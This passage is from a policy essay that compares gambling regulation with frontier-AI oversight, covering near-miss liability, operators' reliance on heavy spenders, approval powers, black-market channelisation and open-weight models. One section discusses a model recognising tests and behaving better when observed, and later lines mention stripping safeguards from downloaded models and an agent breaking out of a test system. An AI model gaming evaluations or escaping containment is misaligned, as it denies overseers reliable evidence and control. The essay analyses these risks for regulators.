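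An accreditation scheme can be designed to partly make up for the missing victims. If developers had to notify outsiders whose systems an AI agent had entered, those outsiders would at least know they had something to complain about. The law could also make developers bear more of the cost. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, based on the catastrophe the developer's conduct might have caused. If an incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning into a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $10 million, even if the actual damage was trivial.

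The calculation is simple, but someone has to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance. If one expert thought the chance was ten times higher and another ten times lower, the award could range from $1 million to $100 million. Courts might still do better with a rough figure than with zero, which is what a victimless near miss usually costs now.

Weil also suggests making every frontier developer liable for a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes. American nuclear law similarly requires the operators of all licensed reactors to help pay after an accident at one. Developers would then have a financial reason to worry about a careless rival, but they would need some way to act on that concern, such as a right to see the rival's audit reports.

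### What safety costs the company

A casino that protects its customers well may lose some of its most profitable ones. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) has the most detailed British figures. It covers 139,152 accounts at seven operators over the year to June 2019, weighted to represent 10.2 million accounts. The table ranks customers by total amount staked.

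| Product | Revenue from the top 1% | Revenue from the top 5% | Revenue from the top 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All online gambling | 37% | 67% | 89% |
| Sports betting | 35% | 65% | 88% |
| Slots | 41% | 70% | 90% |
| Virtual casino games | 60% | 82% | 94% |

The less active half of customers produced only 0.5% of revenue. Customers in the top 1% across all products staked about £70,000 or more in the year, but typically lost only a few thousand pounds because most of the stakes came back as winnings.

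Heavy spending is not the same as harm. Some of these customers are rich, and Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7–12% of people who gambled above suggested safe limits experienced harm. Estimates of the revenue that comes from problem gamblers vary widely:

- In a Finnish survey cited by the review *Gambling consumption and harm*, the 2.8% of gamblers with a gambling problem accounted for 18.8% of spending. Only 29% of the heaviest spenders had a gambling problem.
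- In Connecticut, a 2024 study by Gemini Research attributed 12.4% of lottery revenue and 51% of sports betting revenue to about 2% of people, as the campaign page *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers* reports.
- The French regulator's estimate for its online market was 60%.

The Finnish figure relies on people's poor memory of what they spent. When researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site for their result over the past 30 days, only 4% came within 10% of the correct amount. The French figure relies on an algorithm whose error rates are unpublished. Britain has no official figure, and the Gambling Commission's *Casino revenue from problem gamblers* (2022) confirms that the regulator held no such data.

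Even the Finnish estimate implies a serious conflict of interest. A casino with revenue of £100 million and the Finnish spending pattern would lose almost £19 million if all its problem gamblers stopped. British operators may have lost revenue in a similar way. Forrest and McHale report that large online operators' revenue fell by about 16% while the number of bets and active accounts rose. The Gambling Commission attributed this to the operators' withdrawal from riskier customers.

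Penalties alone would hardly have justified that sacrifice. From 2017 to March 2023, they totalled £188 million across the whole industry, or about £30 million a year, while online operators alone kept £6.4 billion in one year. Forrest and McHale suggest that operators were also trying to head off stricter rules, because the government was reviewing gambling law at the time.

An AI developer's conflict of interest differs from a casino's because few of its paying customers want help with a biological weapon, so it loses almost nothing by refusing. In the earlier example of a filter for weapons requests, false alarms affected about one harmless conversation in 1,000. Even if all of those users left, the developer's losses would be tiny compared with the casino's £19 million. Some safety work also improves the product, since businesses don't want an agent that ignores its instructions.

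For a frontier AI developer, the main expense of further testing is the delay. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and expects a new model to raise that by 20%. Each month of further tests costs it about $167 million in sales, and more if a rival releases first and keeps the customers. Sometimes the dangerous skill is also what customers want. A model that finds security holes is valuable both to companies that need to fix them and to criminals who want to use them, so restricting it can cost the developer substantial revenue.

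Auditors of an AI developer should look hardest at the weeks before a release, when the developer would lose the most from a failed test. If they followed the gambling precedent too literally, they would focus instead on how staff treat the most profitable customers, which is the right focus at a casino.

As in Thomas's plan for a self-regulator, tests that bind every developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, except against developers outside the law's reach. Gambling law can't reduce commercial pressure in this way, because a casino that stops taking money from problem gamblers loses that money even if all its competitors do the same.

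### What a regulator can forbid

The Gambling Commission can close a business by revoking its licence. Frontier developers generally do not hold a licence that could be revoked, and Illinois cannot stop a release on the basis of an audit.

Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator's power to refuse approval matters for testing as well as for punishment. It lets the regulator decide how companies run their tests, because a company that runs the wrong ones cannot sell its product. Companies also test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. AI developers often replace their main models, so they would have a similar reason to cooperate with a regulator that could refuse approval.

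Much of this leverage disappears once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies of these drugs, and five years later they had completed 26. If an AI law lets developers release first and satisfy the auditor afterwards, we should expect some similar delays, even from companies that mean to comply.

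Regulation can start without a veto over releases. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to remove bad products from the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Regulators learned what to ask for along the way, and AI regulators could do the same through audits like those in Illinois. Carpenter and Ezell's own objection to this gradual approach is that the most severe AI failures might be hard to recover from. Legislators who start with audits could reduce that risk by deciding in advance which findings would trigger a power to stop a release.

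The small number of developers helps a regulator in some ways. The regulator can know each company well, and the companies whose data centres host large training runs can tell that a large computation is under way. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may depend on an industry having few companies. Parts of the gambling industry are also concentrated. The seven operators in Forrest and McHale's study had 85.5% of Britain's online betting market, though only 37.5% of its online casino, slots and bingo market.

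But a regulator that oversees few companies has few cases to learn from, and its strongest sanction is hard to use. Victoria kept Crown's casino open partly to protect people who had done nothing wrong. Shutting down one of a handful of AI developers would disrupt every hospital, school and business that relied on its models. Smaller sanctions would be more credible, such as ordering a company to withdraw one model or switch off that model's internet access.

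Often one company trains a model and another puts it to use. The second company may connect the model to its own tools, change the model's instructions or replace the safeguards, and it may know too little about the model to test the result. An AI law could make one company responsible for each safeguard, as the British code does for gambling services that an operator contracts out. It could also require the developer to give its business customers the information they need to test their own versions.

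The hardest difference to design around is that an AI model may detect that it is being tested. The closest gambling parallel is Eddie Tipton's lottery software, which drew numbers normally except on certain dates. Tipton wrote that exception deliberately, but an AI model might learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it. Carpenter and Ezell give this as one reason tests of behaviour can mislead.

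Test results are also weaker evidence of a model's failure rate if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 270 of the 300 trials. Only the other 30 trials then carry information about how it behaves in ordinary use, so the highest plausible failure rate is about 9.5% rather than 1%. The assessor would not know this, because all 300 results would look the same.

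More trials of the same kind would help only a little. Assessors should also sample real use, make tests harder to distinguish from real work, and examine the model's internal workings for signs that it has detected the test. An AI law should not give assessors' reports the same weight as a test house's report on a slot game until assessors can show how often their tests go undetected.

### How many gamblers leave the licensed market

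Player-protection rules protect only people who gamble with licensed operators. Regulators measure this coverage with channelisation, the share of gambling that takes place with those operators. Channelisation is hard to measure because the rest of the gambling takes place with illegal businesses, whose customers may not want to admit using them.

Germany's gambling regulator, the GGL, commissioned Blockchain Research Lab's *Assessing the Black Market for Online Gambling in Germany* (2026), which is based on a survey of 2,000 gamblers. It reports that unlicensed sites took 22.97% of the players' losses, so channelisation, the share that went to licensed sites, was about 77%. The researchers estimate that unlicensed sites' revenue was €547 million in 2024.

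The sample was not representative. Half of the respondents fell into the highest-risk category of the problem gambling questionnaire, far more than any estimate for online gamblers in general. The survey could overstate the illegal share if heavy gamblers use unlicensed sites more, or understate it if people hide their illegal gambling. The size of the market is also uncertain. The €547 million implies a licensed market of about €1.8 billion, but SBC News' *Germany is losing high-value gamblers to the black market* gives the regulator's figure for online gambling revenue as €3.6 billion, which would make the unlicensed share only about 13%. The two totals presumably cover different kinds of gambling.

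Both the regulator and the industry found support for their views in the study. A GGL board member said the study confirmed the authority's earlier assumptions, according to SoloAzar's *Regulated Online Offerings Make Up the Majority of the Market* (2026). But SBC News reports that the GGL had previously put channelisation at 95%, so the new figure hardly confirms that estimate.

The DOCV, Germany's online casino association, called the study's estimate of illegal gambling too low (Focus Gaming News, *German online casino association questions black-market data*). It prefers research by the economist Gunther Schnabl that put channelisation at 50.7% in March 2023. That figure is based on web traffic (Focus Gaming News, *Industry groups warn that half of gambling in Germany takes place on the black market*). Traffic is a poor measure of spending, because someone who looks at a site and leaves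 counts the same as someone who loses €1,000 there.

In Sweden, the estimate of channelisation depends heavily on the method. The regulator put it at 84% in 2025 by averaging a survey estimate of 89% and a web-traffic estimate of 78% (Forschungsstelle Glücksspiel's *Newsletter August 2026 (04/2026)* (2026)). That difference of 11 percentage points is larger than most of the changes people cite as proof that a rule has failed.

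### Do strict rules drive gamblers away?

German operators blame player-protection rules for the losses. Customers of licensed sites can normally deposit no more than €1,000 a month, and until July 2026 they could bet no more than €1 per slot spin. The sports betting association forecast that unlicensed sites would take €300 million to €400 million in bets during the 2026 World Cup and blamed the rules, according to SBC News' *DSWV* (2026). Most of that money would return to players as winnings, so the forecast is not comparable with the €547 million in revenue.

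The GGL's study is consistent with the operators' explanation. Players on unlicensed sites staked more per session, played longer and lost more each month. But a single survey can't establish whether the heavy gambling or the move to unlicensed sites came first. People who want to gamble heavily may look for sites without limits, which would be an argument for looser rules. Or sites without limits may lead people to gamble more heavily, which would be an argument for keeping the rules.

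In Sweden, the most common reason people gave for using unlicensed gambling sites was that they had barred themselves from the licensed ones. Only 53 people answered, so the finding is weak, but it suggests that better bonuses and higher limits on licensed sites would not bring these customers back. A regulator could hardly let them return without defeating the purpose of self-exclusion.

Forschungsstelle Glücksspiel reports an estimate that nearly two-thirds of Austria's online players use unlicensed sites. The country has only one licensed provider of online casino games, so players who want a choice have to leave the legal market even if its protections are mild.

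Germany has raised the maximum stake on a slot spin from €1 to €5. Each spin must last at least five seconds, which allows up to 720 an hour. On a game that pays back 95% of stakes, a player betting the maximum on every spin would lose an average of €36 an hour under the old limit and €180 under the new one. Any players the change brings back from unlicensed sites will have more protection than before, but those who had stayed on licensed sites will have less, and they account for most of the market by the GGL's own figures.

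The other option is to make unlicensed gambling harder to find. DLA Piper's *European regulators join forces to combat illegal online gambling* (2026) counts 208,088 British enforcement actions in the year to September 2025, of which almost 99% were reports of web addresses to search engines. Germany's highest administrative court ruled that existing law did not allow the regulator to order internet access providers to block sites. The Gambling Commission accepts that it can't eliminate illegal gambling and aims to make Britain a difficult market for illegal operators.

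Licensed suppliers may be easier to target than the illegal sites that carry their games, because the suppliers have a British licence to lose. In 2026, the Commission penalised the game supplier Evolution £4.75 million, partly because its games were available on unlicensed websites.

### Open models and developers abroad

People can also use AI outside a regulated market. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run the model. A user can then retrain their copy to ignore its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor, update or switch off that copy. Other developers work in countries with weaker rules.

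AI users also lose less than gamblers do by leaving the regulated market. In Germany, a gambler who wins on an unlicensed site has no enforceable right to the money. Someone who downloads an open model loses only the difference in quality between it and the best model they could have used under supervision.

Overall market share would be a bad measure of how much risk an AI scheme covers. Suppose that audited developers handle 95% of AI use, but that 40 of every 100 people who want help with a serious crime use an unaudited model. The scheme would then reach only 60% of the people it most needs to stop, and they too could switch to an unaudited model as soon as an audited one refused them. Sweden's self-excluded gamblers behave similarly, but a gambler who gets around the rules mainly harms himself and his family, while one successful attacker could harm thousands of people.

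That weakens the case for audits as protection against misuse but doesn't eliminate it. If unaudited models are less capable than audited ones, safeguards on the best models delay criminals' access to the same abilities, which gives defenders time to repair software or prepare vaccines. An assessor should report how large the gap is, because a safeguard achieves very little if it blocks something a free model can already do.

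It matters less that customers can switch models when the risk is an accident inside a company. If an agent breaks out of a developer's test system, the danger does not depend on how many customers have moved to another model. Audits of internal monitoring and release decisions would keep most of their value even if open models became very popular, provided regulators could still oversee the developers themselves.

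Models that an audited company plans to publish have to be tested before release, on the assumption that someone will remove the safeguards. A faulty slot game can be taken off the market the same day, but a published model stays on the computers of everyone who has downloaded it.

Developers could also move to avoid the rules. British gambling law applies to anyone who serves British customers, even from equipment abroad, and an AI law could likewise apply to anyone who sells access to a model. It would not reach a free download from a foreign website. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that AI needs common international rules much more than medicines do, because its harms can spread across borders. They also caution against assuming that the weakest rules will win, since European drug regulation used to be less strict than American regulation and then moved towards the American standard.

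Suppliers also give governments some leverage over AI developers. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power, and a government could require the data centres under its control to report very large training runs or refuse customers that had skipped an audit. This would not stop a small group from modifying a model it had already downloaded, but it could make it harder to train the next frontier model in secret.

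AI developers will probably tell legislators, as German casinos do, that strict rules help only the companies that ignore them. Legislators will need their own evidence to judge that claim. They could fund a regular independent survey of which models people use for sensitive work and why they switched, and ask assessors to run the same misuse tests on the best open models. Without this evidence, they will have to choose between the industry's figure and the regulator's, as Germany's states have had to.
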